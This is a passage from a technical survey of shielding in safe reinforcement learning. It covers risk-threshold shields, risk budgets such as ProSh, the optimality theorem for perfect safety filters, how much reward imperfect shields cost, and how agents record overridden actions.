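A shield with a 5 per cent threshold may allow every one of these steps. Suppose the robot slides into the lava on 1 per cent of its moves east and can always escape to the north. The calculated risk of each move east is then 1 per cent, because the calculation assumes that the robot will go north immediately afterwards. If the robot moves east again instead, the calculated risk is still 1 per cent. Over the fifteen moves to the charger, the total risk is 14 per cent, although the risk calculated for each move is well below the threshold.

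The relative rules have the same weakness. In *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, the shield that limits the difference in risk did not restrict the reward-seeking drone, which had a 24 per cent chance of an accident against a limit of 20 per cent. In a power-management task with a limit of 1 per cent, the same type of shield allowed every action, and the agent reached a bad state with a probability of 48 per cent. The paper describes the threshold of such shields as hard to tune. In many of its tests, the shield either behaved like a zero-risk shield or had no effect.

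The designers could divide the total limit equally among the steps. To keep the risk over 100 steps below 5 per cent, each step could have a risk of at most 0.05 per cent. This is safe but stricter than necessary, because it forbids a single action with a risk of 0.1 per cent even if the other 99 steps carry no risk. The limit per step also becomes tiny in long tasks. One test in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) had episodes of 600 steps and a safety limit of 1 per cent, so equal shares would allow less than 0.002 per cent per step.

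### Sharing out a total risk

A shield can use a limit on total risk more efficiently by giving some states a larger share than others. But allowing more risk in one state leaves less for the others, so there may be no best way to divide it, as with the two shortcuts in the previous section. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* proves this with a five-state example. Here is a version with smaller numbers.

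A lift takes a robot to floor 1 or floor 2 with equal probability. Each floor has a safe route and a shortcut with a 10 per cent risk, and the total risk must not exceed 5 per cent. A policy of taking the shortcut on only one floor, whether floor 1 or floor 2, has a total risk of $0.5\times 0.1=0.05$, which is within the limit. A shield that never interferes with a safe policy must therefore allow both shortcuts. But it then also allows a robot to take the shortcut on whichever floor it reaches, which exceeds the limit with a total risk of 10 per cent.

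The shield cannot tell these robots apart on floor 1, because it observes only that the robot is trying to take the shortcut. Whether this is acceptable depends on what the robot would have done on floor 2. The paper proves that for every limit strictly between 0 and 1, there is an environment in which no shield can both guarantee the limit and allow every safe policy. The conflict disappears when the limit is 0, because an action that adds any risk is then unacceptable whatever happens elsewhere.

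The paper considers two simple ways to deal with the unseen floor. An optimistic shield assumes the robot would have been as safe as possible there, so it allows the shortcut on both floors and can exceed the limit. A pessimistic shield assumes the worst and allows neither shortcut. In the experiments, the pessimistic shield was overly conservative, and the optimistic one had no advantage over the relative shield.

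In between are the saturated shields from the previous section, which could not allow another policy without breaking the limit. In the lift example, one of them allows the shortcut only on floor 1, another only on floor 2. A shield can also divide the allowance, letting the robot take the shortcut with probability up to $p$ on floor 1 and up to $1-p$ on floor 2. The total risk is then at most

$$0.5\times 0.1\,p+0.5\times 0.1\,(1-p)=0.05,$$

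so every value of $p$ gives a different saturated shield.

The paper's method approaches such a shield by adding one requested choice at a time and checking the total risk after each addition. If the agent is already running, the changes may take effect only in the next episode. If the shield updated immediately, it would allow the shortcut on whichever floor the robot reached, and the total risk would again be 10 per cent.

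With a risk limit of 20 per cent, the shield built while running allowed 54 per cent of the reward-seeking drone's actions at a total risk of 16 per cent, compared with 21 per cent of actions under the zero-risk shield. When the drone acted at random, both shields allowed 72 per cent of its actions. The random drone probably used up its risk allowance in too many different situations for the shield to learn which ones mattered.

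Designers who care more about some actions than others can choose a shield by weighing what it forbids. Dräger, Forejt and colleagues (2015), in *Permissive Controller Synthesis for Probabilistic Systems*, attach a penalty to each forbidden action and look for the set of permitted actions with the lowest total penalty. The penalties are only for comparing designs, and the agent never receives them. Suppose forbidding the shortcut carries a penalty of 3 on floor 1 and 1 on floor 2. If the shield can allow the shortcut on either floor but not both, the best design allows it on floor 1. Designers can also weight each penalty by how often the agent is likely to need the action.

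In the paper's running example, a robot moves between four locations, and another robot sometimes blocks its way. The requirement limits travel time instead of accidents, but it works the same way. The best design forbids one action if the expected number of moves must not exceed 5, and none if the limit is 16.

Finding the best design is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm is fast on every instance. Dräger and colleagues prove this using the knapsack problem, the problem of choosing the most valuable items that fit within a weight limit. Their software improves the design as it runs, and users can stop it early and still have a valid one.

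Even with penalties, there may be no optimal design if a design can forbid actions at random. Suppose a robot can wait or leave, and it must eventually leave. Forbidding it to wait on 1 per cent of occasions is enough, and so is 0.1 per cent. Any positive fraction works, but zero does not, so there is no least restrictive design. This problem cannot arise if each state has a fixed list of permitted actions, because there are then only finitely many designs.

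Some early work on safe reinforcement learning also computed restrictions before learning began. Jansen and colleagues count *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning for MDPs*, by Junges, Jansen and others (2016), among the first works to add formal safety requirements this way. Such methods depend on assumptions about what the designers know about the environment.

### Keeping a risk budget in the state

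The shield can also give the agent a risk budget and let it learn where to use it, instead of fixing the division in advance. *PROSH* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) does this without a model of the environment. Its method, ProSh, adds to the state a number $x$, the expected cost that the agent may still incur, so the agent observes $(s,x)$. If an accident has a cost of 1 and ends the episode, the expected cost is the probability of an accident, ignoring discounting.

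The agent proposes a probability for each action and a budget $y$ to go with it. A learned critic estimates $C(s,a)$, the lowest expected cost achievable after action $a$. The shield raises any $y$ that is below this estimate and then checks whether the average budget of the proposed actions, $t$, is within $x$. If it isn't, the shield mixes in the action with the lowest estimated cost, $b$, with probability

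$$\lambda=\frac{t-x}{t-C(s,b)},$$

again without discounting. For example, suppose the robot has a budget of 0.05 and proposes a shortcut that needs 0.2, while the safest action has a cost of 0.01. Then $\lambda=0.15/0.19\approx 0.79$. The robot takes the shortcut with probability 0.21 and the safest action with probability 0.79, for an expected cost of 0.05.

A shield that evaluates each action separately would forbid this shortcut. In an example from the paper with a cost limit of 0.5, the best safe policy chooses between a costly and a harmless action with equal probability and earns a reward of 0.5. A conventional shield blocks the costly action. But the guarantee applies only to the average, so a robot that happens to take the shortcut faces the higher risk.

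After the action, the budget changes to

$$x' = y - C(s,a) + C(s'), \qquad C(s')=\min_{a'}C(s',a').$$

Suppose $y=0.05$ and $C(s,a)=0.01$, which leaves 0.04 to spare. The robot has a one-in-three chance of reaching a cell where even the safest behaviour carries a risk of 0.03, and otherwise it reaches a harmless one. Its new budget is 0.07 in the first case and 0.04 in the second, which averages 0.05. The spare budget is still 0.04 in both cases, so bad luck does not reduce it.

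Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that if the starting budget $x_0$ is at least large enough for the safest behaviour, the expected discounted cost is at most

$$x_0+\frac{2\Delta}{1-\gamma_c},$$

where $\Delta$ is the critic's largest error and $\gamma_c$ is the discount factor for costs. This holds during training too, but the second term can be large. If $\gamma_c=0.99$ and the critic is wrong by at most 0.001, it is 0.2, four times the budget in the example. The error would have to be below 0.00005 to bring it under 0.01. A critic that has just started learning will be much less accurate, so the theorem promises little at the stage when an untrained agent is most dangerous. Users can compensate by starting with a budget below the real limit.

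The paper also proves that, as the critic's error approaches zero, the shielded agent can earn as much reward as the best policy that meets the limit. The proof covers only deterministic environments. In stochastic environments, the update rule gives every possible next state the same spare budget, even if the agent could use it much better in one than in another. The researchers suggest learning how to distribute it, but leave this for future work.

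ProSh was tested on six simulated control tasks from the Safety Gymnasium benchmark, with three runs of each. It stayed within the cost limit throughout in two running tasks, and after a short initial period in two circling tasks. It sometimes exceeded the limit in the other two, where a simulated robot had to reach a goal while avoiding hazards. In those two tasks it was still much safer than four of the five methods it was compared with, but it earned less reward than two of them. The fifth, PPO-Saute, which also tracks a remaining budget, was the only consistently safe method, but it earned very little in the tasks with hazards. In one of the running tasks, PPO-Saute was safe and earned more than ProSh.

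### Thresholds when the model is still being learned

ProSh learns costs directly, whereas the adaptive shield of Brorholt and colleagues learns the transition probabilities and recomputes the risk of each action from them. By default, its absolute risk threshold is 5 per cent over the next 100 steps, its fallback margin is 1 percentage point, and the shield updates after every 1,000 episodes. The table gives the final policies' results, averaged over 100 training runs. Rewards are not comparable between environments.

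| Environment | Task | Reward | Chance of an unsafe episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | Keep a vertical distance from another plane | 14.89 | 8.3% |
| Antlion | Walk around a predator to a goal | 5.27 | 4.4% |
| Sinkholes | Reach goals of different value without falling into holes | 57.05 | 3.7% |
| Crossroads | Choose between a safe road and a more rewarding one | 5.12 | 0.0% |
| Gravity | Visit checkpoints near a gravity well without crashing | 8.27 | 4.0% |

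The aircraft exceeded 5 per cent even though its episodes last only 20 steps, well within the look-ahead. The threshold does not limit risk over the whole episode, because the shield ignores risk the agent has already taken. The threshold also does not apply when no action meets it. The shield then uses its fallback rule, as it mostly had to in this environment.

The researchers state three goals: a final policy that meets the safety threshold, a high reward, and few violations during training. They say the third competes directly with the other two. An agent that explores cautiously may never find a faster or safer route.

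A longer look-ahead made the agent safer in the gravity and crossroads environments, as described earlier, but it also reduced the reward. In the gravity environment, the agent earned 24.61 with a look-ahead of 6 steps, 19.36 with 50 and only 1.24 with 200. At the crossroads, the agent earned 9.57 on the risky road and 5.12 on the safe one.

In the aircraft environment, shields that assumed the worst about uncertain probabilities during training sometimes led to riskier final policies than shields that assumed the best. The agent found an imperfect route early and flew it often, so the route's risk became well known. Other routes looked worse because the agent had little data on them, so the pessimistic shield kept it on the first route. Optimistic shields let it try the alternatives.

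More frequent updates did not reliably help either. In the gravity environment, updating every 250 episodes instead of every 2,000 reduced the chance of an unsafe episode from 8.2 per cent to zero, but it also lowered the reward from 12.92 to −2.32. In the antlion environment, the more frequent updates lowered the reward from 6.06 to −10.74 and raised the chance of an unsafe episode from 4.0 to 9.7 per cent. Brorholt and colleagues suggest starting with an optimistic shield and tightening the threshold during training, but they kept the threshold fixed in their experiments.

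## When a shield lowers the best achievable reward

How much a shield lowers the reward depends on the policy used for comparison. Suppose a robot's charger is two cells to the east, and the cell between them is a pedestrian walkway that the robot must not enter. A wall blocks the way south. On the step after it reaches the charger, the robot plugs in and receives a reward of 1. The discount factor is 0.9.

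If the robot ignored the rule and drove straight across, it would plug in at step 3, and the reward would be worth $0.9^2 = 0.81$. The shortest safe route goes up one row, across and down again, so the robot plugs in at step 5. If the shield also forbids the three cells north of the walkway, because its designers overestimated how far pedestrians stray, the robot has to go up four rows and back down, and it plugs in at step 11.

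| Policy | Plugs in at step | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Best unrestricted policy | 3 | 0.810 |
| Best safe policy | 5 | 0.656 |
| Best policy under this shield | 11 | 0.349 |
| Shielded policy partway through training | 15 | 0.229 |

The safety rule causes the drop from 0.810 to 0.656, and no shield that enforces the rule can avoid it. The drop from 0.656 to 0.349, a loss of 47 per cent, occurs because the shield forbids a safe route. The last drop is due to unfinished training and may disappear if training continues. Comparing 0.349 with 0.810 gives a loss of 57 per cent, but a better shield could recover only part of it.

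Brorholt and colleagues' results can be broken down in a similar way. In their gravity environment, the unshielded agent earned 30.35 on average, but its final policy had a 99.2 per cent chance of an unsafe episode. With a shield computed from the true probabilities, the agent earned 19.86 and the chance of an unsafe episode was 4.5 per cent. With the default adaptive shield, which had to estimate the probabilities, it earned 8.27 at about the same risk. A little under half of the total drop came from limiting the risk, and the rest from having to estimate the probabilities. This split is approximate because these are trained agents, not optimal policies.

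An unshielded agent can do everything a shielded one can, so its best achievable reward is at least as high. But most experiments compare the two after a limited amount of training, when the shielded agent can still earn more. In *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning*, Hunt, Fulton and colleagues (2020) trained agents using PPO, with and without a shield that replaced unsafe actions with random safe ones. In a cruise-control task, the shielded agent reached a median final reward of 967 without any unsafe actions. The unshielded agent took 13,983 unsafe actions and reached only 529, so it had not found its best policy.

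Another of their tasks rewarded the agent for cleaning up messes. Hitting an obstacle created more messes, so an agent could earn more by behaving unsafely. The unshielded agent took 3,819 unsafe actions and still finished with a slightly lower reward than the shielded agent, −0.25 against −0.225. The task was hard for both agents to learn.

### A perfect shield preserves the best safe policy

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a perfect shield need not prevent an agent from eventually earning as much reward as the best safe policy.

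Their definition of a perfect shield starts with $\Omega^*$, the largest set of states from which some policy can avoid failure forever with certainty. Suppose a car is 20 metres from a cliff and can brake at 5 metres per second squared. It can stop in time from any speed up to about 14 metres per second, so it is in $\Omega^*$ at 13 but outside it at 15, even though it hasn't yet gone over the edge. The safe action set $A_s(s)$ contains the actions after which every possible next state is still in $\Omega^*$.

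A perfect shield $\sigma$ has two properties in every state of $\Omega^*$:

$$\sigma(s,a)\in A_s(s)\ \text{ for every } a\in A, \qquad \sigma(s,a)=a\ \text{ for every } a\in A_s(s).$$

The shield always executes a safe action. It never changes a proposed action that is already safe, and it can replace an unsafe one with any safe action.

The researchers then treat the shield as part of the environment. In this filtered Markov decision process, the agent can propose anything, and the result is whatever follows from the executed action:

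$$P_\sigma(s'\mid s,a)=P(s'\mid s,\sigma(s,a)), \qquad r_\sigma(s,a)=r(s,\sigma(s,a)).$$

The theorem has three parts. First, an agent that starts in $\Omega^*$ never leaves it during training, however bad its policy is. Second, any algorithm that converges on ordinary decision processes of this kind also converges on the filtered one. Third, if the policy's return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible in the filtered process, running the policy through the same shield gives a return within $\varepsilon$ of the best safe policy's. The shield has to stay on after training because the learned policy may still propose unsafe actions.

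The safety part follows from the definition of the shield, and the convergence part holds because the filtered process is an ordinary decision process. The optimality part holds because the agent can still take every safe action by proposing it, and every unsafe proposal has the same effect as some safe action. For example, suppose a robot beside the lava can earn 0.60 by going north, 0.70 by going east and 0.50 by going west. South is unsafe, and the shield replaces it with north, so proposing south also earns 0.60. The maximum is 0.70, as it would be if south were not an option. Replacing south with east would create a tie at 0.70 but would not change the maximum.

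The same is true in every state and for any estimate $V$ of future returns:

$$\max_{a\in A}\big[r_\sigma(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim P_\sigma}V(s')\big]=\max_{a\in A_s(s)}\big[r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim P}V(s')\big].$$

(The proof uses a supremum, which also covers cases where no single action is best.) Repeating this calculation gives the optimal values. Each repetition multiplies the largest difference between any two estimates by at most $\gamma$, so every starting estimate leads to the same result. The calculation is the same with the shield as with the unsafe actions removed, so the optimal values are the same too.

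This argument also works for an imperfect shield, as long as it never changes and always executes a verified action. The best policy under such a shield earns as much as the best policy that uses only verified actions. The best achievable reward therefore depends on which actions the shield forbids, but not on how it replaces them.

In 2020, Hunt and colleagues proved a theorem similar to the one Oh and colleagues describe as the first of its kind. It shows that if a learning algorithm finds an optimal policy in the original environment, then with random safe replacement it finds the safe policy with the highest reward. Oh and colleagues reply that earlier work of this type did not define the largest safe set, and that an optimality proof cannot cover every safe policy without it. Their theorem closes this gap, though most of the reasoning about convergence was already available.

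### Conditions for convergence

The convergence argument comes from Alshiekh and colleagues, who combine the shield and the environment into a product Markov decision process whose states each pair an environment state with a shield state. The argument works only if the shield's replacement rule stays constant and the agent observes any shield memory that affects what happens next.

A constant rule can still be random. If the agent submits no safe action, the shield may choose north or east with equal probability, provided the probabilities never change over time. They can depend on the state and on the agent's submitted ranking of actions. But a shield that switches from north to west after a week of training breaks the condition.

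A shield that replaces unsafe proposals with the safe action with the highest $Q$-value can also break it, because the $Q$-values change as the agent learns. Having the agent submit a ranking of actions avoids this problem, because the ranking contains the agent's current preferences.

The water tank described earlier shows why memory matters. Its valve must keep each new setting for three seconds. Suppose the tank contains 50 litres, the valve is open, and the agent proposes closing it. If the valve has been open for three seconds, it closes. If it opened one second ago, the shield keeps it open, and more water flows in. An agent that observes only the water level and the valve setting will see the same proposal produce different results, depending on when the valve last switched. Adding the time since the last switch to the agent's observations lets it tell these cases apart. For a simple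 rule such as "never enter the lava", the shield usually needs no memory beyond the environment's current state.

The theorem of Oh and colleagues likewise requires a shield that does not change over time. Several of its other assumptions, such as bounded rewards and starting every training episode in $\Omega^*$, are technical or easy to meet in a simulator. Starting safely is harder if someone switches the shield on while the car is already moving too fast to stop.

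The environment's transition probabilities and rewards must also stay constant. This condition fails if a robot's brakes wear out, or if the robot shares a warehouse with others that are still learning. The set $\Omega^*$ must also contain at least one state, so the theorem does not apply where every action carries some risk, as on the wet floor described earlier.

The least realistic assumption is that the shield is perfect, which would require its designers to know $\Omega^*$ exactly. This is hard for the reasons given earlier, such as uncertain models and coarse grids. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that dynamic programming, the standard exact method, does not scale beyond six continuous state dimensions. They had to use approximate shields in their experiments because the simulated cars have 40 or more observation dimensions.

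Convergence also depends on the conditions in each algorithm's proof, such as suitable step sizes and enough attempts at each action. Such proofs exist for Q-learning with a table of values, but they do not generally cover the neural networks that most continuous control tasks require.

### What an imperfect shield costs

In the charger example, the detour is six steps longer than the shortest safe route. If a forbidden route is $d$ steps shorter than the best remaining one, and the only reward is at the end, the shield costs a fraction

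$$1-\gamma^d$$

of the best safe return. With $d=6$, this is 47 per cent if $\gamma=0.9$ but only 6 per cent if $\gamma=0.99$. If the forbidden cells block the only way to the charger, the loss is 100 per cent for any discount factor.

The loss builds up wherever the shield rules out the best safe action. After its first move north, the robot should turn east, but the shield makes it continue north for three more rows. Measured from the starting cell, these three moves reduce the achievable reward by 0.125, 0.101 and 0.082. They add up to about 0.31, which is the whole difference between 0.656 and 0.349.

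This way of counting gives a general limit. Suppose that in every state the best allowed action is worth at most $\delta$ less than the best safe action, assuming the agent can behave optimally afterwards. The total loss is then at most

$$\delta+\gamma\delta+\gamma^2\delta+\dots=\frac{\delta}{1-\gamma}.$$

If $\delta=0.01$ and $\gamma=0.9$, the limit is 0.1. The actual loss is often far smaller, because the limit assumes a loss at every step, but many small restrictions can add up.

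*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (2019) measured how much reward was lost to shielding on cart-pole, a standard problem in which a moving cart must keep a pole balanced. A shield that kept the system within a set of states known to be safe earned the lowest reward, because the cart couldn't move very far. A more permissive shield, which also used a recovery policy, earned more. The unshielded policy earned the most and happened to be perfectly safe in this test too, so the shields provided a safety guarantee but prevented no accidents.

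An overly strict shield does not lower the best achievable reward if it still allows at least one optimal safe policy. For example, it can forbid one of two equally short safe routes, or every cell in a part of the warehouse that the robot has no reason to visit. A shield might therefore block 90 per cent of all safe actions without lowering the best achievable reward, while another makes the task impossible by blocking a single doorway. The effect also depends on the task. If the charger were north of the robot instead of east, the shield in the example would not lower the best achievable reward.

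Some of Alshiekh and colleagues' experiments fit this pattern. In the water-tank task, the energy used depended on the water level, and several levels were better than those around them. Q-learning and SARSA both reached an optimal policy with and without the shield, but much sooner with it. In the submarine game Seaquest, the shield made the submarine surface before its oxygen ran out and stopped it from surfacing when it had enough oxygen but hadn't yet collected any divers. The agent performed about as well as it did without the shield.

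In their 15-by-9 grid, by contrast, most of the shielded robots settled on suboptimal paths because of how they learned. The researchers had computed the shield from a precise model of the grid, and one shielded robot found the optimal path, so the shield had not ruled that path out.

### The Safety Gymnasium experiments

Oh and colleagues tested their approach on two Safety Gymnasium tasks with a simulated car that had two independently driven wheels. In the Goal task, the car had to reach a fixed point inside a square wall without touching the wall or any of four pillars. It earned reward for getting closer and a bonus for arriving. In the Circle task, it had to drive along a circle as fast as possible without crossing the wall.

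They built two shields, both using a fallback policy learned in simulation. The value-based shield used a neural network to estimate whether the car could stay safe, and switched to the fallback if the estimate was too low. The rollout-based shield simulated the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback. It accepted the action only if the car came almost to a standstill without a violation.

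With both shields, the agents learned using soft actor-critic (SAC). The two baselines were SAC without a shield, in episodes that ended at the first violation, and constrained policy optimization (CPO), which tries to keep the expected cost of violations within a set limit. Each method had five training runs, each lasting 100,000 steps for Goal and 150,000 for Circle.

| Method | Goal: violations in training | Goal: final return | Circle: violations in training | Circle: final return |
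|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, rollout-based shield | none | about the same as unshielded SAC | none | highest |
| SAC, value-based shield | fewer than either baseline | about the same as unshielded SAC | fewer than either baseline | about the same as unshielded SAC |
| SAC, no shield | second most | about the same as with a shield | most | below the rollout-based shield |
| CPO | most | much lower; caught up with longer training | second most | very low; reached the level of unshielded SAC with longer training |

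These results show that a good approximate shield can prevent violations without an obvious loss of reward. They do not directly test the theorem, because nobody knows what the best safe policy would earn on these tasks. Also, neither shield is known to be perfect. For example, the rollout-based shield rejects a safe action if its learned fallback cannot stop the car within 100 steps. It also had the simulator as its model, which a real car would not have.

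On the Circle task, the rollout-based shield led to a higher return than unshielded SAC, even though unshielded SAC had stopped improving. As with the cruise-control task, the shield must have helped the agent learn, not raised the best achievable return. Oh and colleagues suggest that the unshielded car often hit the wall when driving fast along the circle, while the shield kept it practising useful manoeuvres. In the Goal task, the car could often reach its target without going near an obstacle, so the shield had less effect on learning.

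The comparison also leaves out the training needed to build the shields. Training the safety policy took 2 million steps, 20 times the number allotted to training on the Goal task. The violation counts cover only the later training of the task policy, and a safety policy that learns by trial and error presumably has to crash many times first. Researchers can reuse a shield for other tasks in the same environment, so they don't have to repeat this training for each task.

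CPO was also at a disadvantage because it had 64 neurons per layer, while the other methods had 256. These figures are in the appendix, although the main text describes model capacity as identical across methods. The comparison with unshielded SAC is not affected.

### When the shield changes during training

The convergence arguments require a fixed shield, but designers may want to relax a strict one as they collect data. Each change to the shield alters what happens when the agent proposes certain actions, so part of what the agent has learned becomes wrong.

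Suppose the shield in the charger example at first makes the robot wait whenever it proposes a forbidden move. From the cell one row above its starting point, the best allowed move is north, worth $0.9^9=0.387$. Proposing east only wastes a step, so it is worth 0.349. The designers then correct the shield, and east becomes the best move, with a true value of $0.9^3=0.729$. The robot's table still lists east at 0.349, so it keeps going north. If it explores on 5 per cent of steps and chooses among four moves, it will try east about once in 80 visits to the cell.

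The first attempt can even lower the estimated value of east. If the robot has never been in the next cell, its estimated value there may be 0. With a step size of 0.1, the update then changes the value of east from 0.349 to 0.314. The robot has to find the rest of the route by exploring before the estimate can rise.

When Brorholt and colleagues first updated their adaptive shield, after 1,000 episodes, the reward dropped in three of their five environments because the new shield was usually very different from the old one. The reward recovered as the agent adapted. They also tested a version in which the agent could explore only actions that the shield allowed. In two environments, this restriction prevented the agent from discovering better routes.

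A change in the shield doesn't always cause a setback. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022), agents trained with a shield for 1,000 episodes before the researchers removed it. They still did better than agents that had never had one, because the shield had helped them find rewards that were otherwise rare. Gradually reducing the probability of using the shield worked even better and came close to permanent shielding. But the agents no longer had a safety guarantee once the shield was gone.

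*Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration* (Anderson, Verma and colleagues, 2020) changes the shield during training while keeping the safety guarantee. Its method, Revel, starts with a simple safe controller and a set of states that the controller provably never leaves. A neural network proposes actions, and the controller takes over if a proposal could lead outside the set. After a series of updates to the network, Revel builds a new controller that imitates the combined policy as closely as possible, and proves that it is also safe. The shield stays fixed during each series of updates, so the agent learns in a stable environment. In tests on continuous control problems, Revel found better policies than methods whose shields never changed.

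### Is the trade-off inherent?

Oh and colleagues conclude that the trade-off between safety and performance "is not inherent". They call the opposite view a misconception and cite several papers that express it, including Anderson and colleagues' paper on Revel. But the two groups can both be right, because Anderson and colleagues object to fixed shields that unnecessarily limit exploration, whereas the theorem assumes a shield that forbids nothing unnecessarily.

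*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set* (Gros, Zanon and Bemporad, 2020) shows that projection can produce a suboptimal action even if the agent knows the exact value of every safe one. Suppose a robot may drive at up to 0.4 m/s. Its $Q$-values are 0.8 at 0.2 m/s, 0.5 at 0.4 m/s and 1.0 at 0.9 m/s. The last value is only a guess, since the robot has never been allowed to drive that fast. The robot proposes 0.9 m/s, and the shield reduces this to 0.4 m/s, which is worth 0.5, although driving at 0.2 m/s would have been worth 0.8.

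This does not contradict the theorem, because the agent in the filtered process learns the value of its proposals. It would learn that proposing 0.9 is worth only 0.5 and propose 0.2 instead. Gros and colleagues recommend a different method, choosing the action with the best $Q$-value from the safe set without projecting. Either method finds the best safe action here, but adding a projection to an agent that learned without one may fail to find it.

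Many practical algorithms lack the convergence guarantee that the theorem assumes. Anderson and colleagues derive an upper bound on how far the average cost of Revel's successive controllers can exceed that of the best one. One term in this bound is proportional to the probability that the shield overrides the network, and it does not shrink with more training, because the network learns nothing useful from a step in which the shield chose the action. Since this is only an upper bound, the actual loss may be smaller or zero.

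The claim holds if the shield is perfect and unchanging, the agent eventually finds the optimum, and "performance" means the return of the best safe policy. If performance is instead compared with the best unrestricted policy, the claim fails when unsafe behaviour earns more reward. In the crossroads environment described earlier, an agent whose shield rules out the risky road cannot earn the extra reward that road offers.

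Oh and colleagues write that an imperfect shield is enough if it is "sufficiently permissive", but their theorem covers only perfect shields. A natural definition of "sufficiently permissive" would be that the shield allows at least one optimal safe policy. Designers generally can't check this before training, because they would need to know the optimal policy already. The researchers advise using the most permissive shield available. Allowing more safe actions can never lower the optimum, but it gives the agent more to explore, so an agent with a stricter shield may earn more reward in a short training run.

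## What the agent learns from an overridden action

Suppose the robot beside the lava proposes south and the shield executes east. The agent updates itself using a learning tuple, which contains a state, an action, a reward and a next state. The reward and next state result from going east, but the recorded action can be either south or east.

### Four ways to record an override

Krasowski and colleagues list four options. Let $a$ be the proposed action, $a^\varphi$ the executed action, $r$ the observed reward and $s'$ the next state.

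| Learning tuple | Their name | What the agent records |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed action, observed reward | naive | $(s, a, s', r)$ |
| Proposed action, reward minus a penalty | adaption penalty | $(s, a, s', r - \text{penalty})$ |
| Executed action, observed reward | safe action | $(s, a^\varphi, s', r)$ |
| Both | both | the second and third tuples together |

If the shield doesn't intervene, the proposed and executed actions are the same and there is no penalty, so the options differ only after an override.

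A single Q-learning update shows how much they can differ. Suppose the robot receives a reward of 1 for its move east, the discount factor is 0.9, and the highest estimate in the next cell is 10. With a step size of 1, the new estimate simply replaces the old one, and it is

$$1 + 0.9 \times 10 = 10.$$

Before the update, the robot's estimate for east is 10, which is correct. Its estimate for south is 12, an initial guess the robot has never been able to check. The override penalty is 2.

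| Learning tuple | New estimate for south | New estimate for east | What the robot prefers next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed action, observed reward | 10 | 10 | either |
| Proposed action, reward minus a penalty | 8 | 10 | east |
| Executed action, observed reward | 12 | 10 | south |
| Both | 8 | 10 | east |

With the first tuple, the robot becomes indifferent between proposing south and proposing east. Its estimates are accurate while the shield is on, because both proposals lead to the same result.

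With the third tuple, the robot keeps proposing south forever, because each override updates the estimate for east and leaves the estimate for south at 12. Exploration doesn't help, because the shield also blocks south when the robot proposes it at random.

The penalty ranks south below east only because the robot already had an accurate estimate for east. If that estimate had been 3, south would still rank higher at 8 after the penalty, and the robot would keep proposing south until it happened to try east. Recording both actions avoids this delay, because the same override also raises the estimate for east from 3 to 10. According to Krasowski and colleagues, Alshiekh and colleagues trained their agents on executed actions and suggested using both tuples to get more information from each step.

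The robot's estimate of 12 for south may do no harm if the shield always replaces south with the best safe action. But the shield might instead make the robot brake, which is worth only 5. A robot that records executed actions then learns that braking is worth 5 but keeps its estimate of 12 for south, so it proposes south again and brakes again, even though going east would earn 10. A robot that records its proposals lowers its estimate for south to 5 after one override and then chooses east.

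The wrong estimate also affects other cells. To update the value of a move into this cell, Q-learning uses the cell's highest action estimate. With a reward of 1, the update target is $1 + 0.9 \times 12 = 11.8$ instead of 10. Leaving unsafe actions out of the maximum prevents this error.

### Q-learning with projection

The speed-limit example in the previous section showed the same problem with continuous actions. Projection relied on a guess about an unsafe speed and executed a safe but poor one. Gros and colleagues conclude that projection generally disrupts Q-learning.

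They prove that their alternative, choosing the safe action with the highest estimated value, gives the best safe policy if the estimates for all safe actions are correct. The proof is by contradiction, because a better safe policy would have to choose, in some state, a safe action with a higher value than the highest available.

The learning update must also consider only safe actions in the next state. SARSA already does this, because it uses the value of the action the agent takes next, which is always safe under this rule.

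### The shield as part of the environment

Recording the proposed action makes sense if the shield counts as part of the environment, as in the filtered decision process described earlier. Hunt and colleagues implement their random-replacement shield this way, as code wrapped around the simulator. The learning algorithm needs no changes and no signal that an override took place.

Krasowski and colleagues write out how this changes the agent's decision process. Suppose the shield replaces an unsafe proposal with safe action $\tilde a$ with probability $\pi_r(\tilde a \mid s)$. For every unsafe proposal, the reward and the transition probabilities become averages over the possible replacements:

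$$r_r(s)=\sum_{\tilde a}\pi_r(\tilde a\mid s)\,r(s,\tilde a), \qquad T_r(s,s')=\sum_{\tilde a}\pi_r(\tilde a\mid s)\,T(s,\tilde a,s').$$

For example, suppose east, north and west are safe and worth 10, 7 and 4, and the shield chooses among them with equal probability. Proposing south is worth 7, the average of the three, so the robot learns to prefer east without any penalty. In the earlier example, the robot was indifferent only because the shield always replaced south with the best safe action.

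The wrapper also lets the shield and the agent use different information. In the experiments of Hunt and colleagues, an object detector locates the hazards for the shield, while the agent learns from the whole image. In one task, a simple game, the agent collects crosses and avoids circles. The shield tracks the agent and the circles but not the crosses, because they don't affect safety. With PPO, shielded and unshielded agents both reached a final reward of 10.5, but the unshielded agents took 7,500 unsafe actions during training and the shielded agents took none. In a second task, where the agent had to find a goal among obstacles, the final reward was 0.228 with the shield and 0.233 without it, and the unshielded agents took 3,733 unsafe actions. These figures are medians over at least four runs. They show that PPO can learn behind such a wrapper, but the experiments didn't compare different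 learning tuples.

The main alternative is to treat the shield as part of the policy. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) compares the two arrangements. If the shield belongs to the environment, the critic has to learn the shield's effect from experience. If the shield belongs to the policy, the projection becomes the policy's last step, and the algorithm calculates how a change in the proposed action would change the executed one. This requires a differentiable projection and more computation.

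Markgraf and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, both arrangements have the same optimal value functions. The choice between them therefore affects how the agent learns but not the best return it could reach. Their theory covers algorithms derived directly from the policy-gradient formula. They leave out PPO and soft actor-critic because the modifications in those algorithms would need much longer derivations.

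### Why on-policy methods need the proposed action

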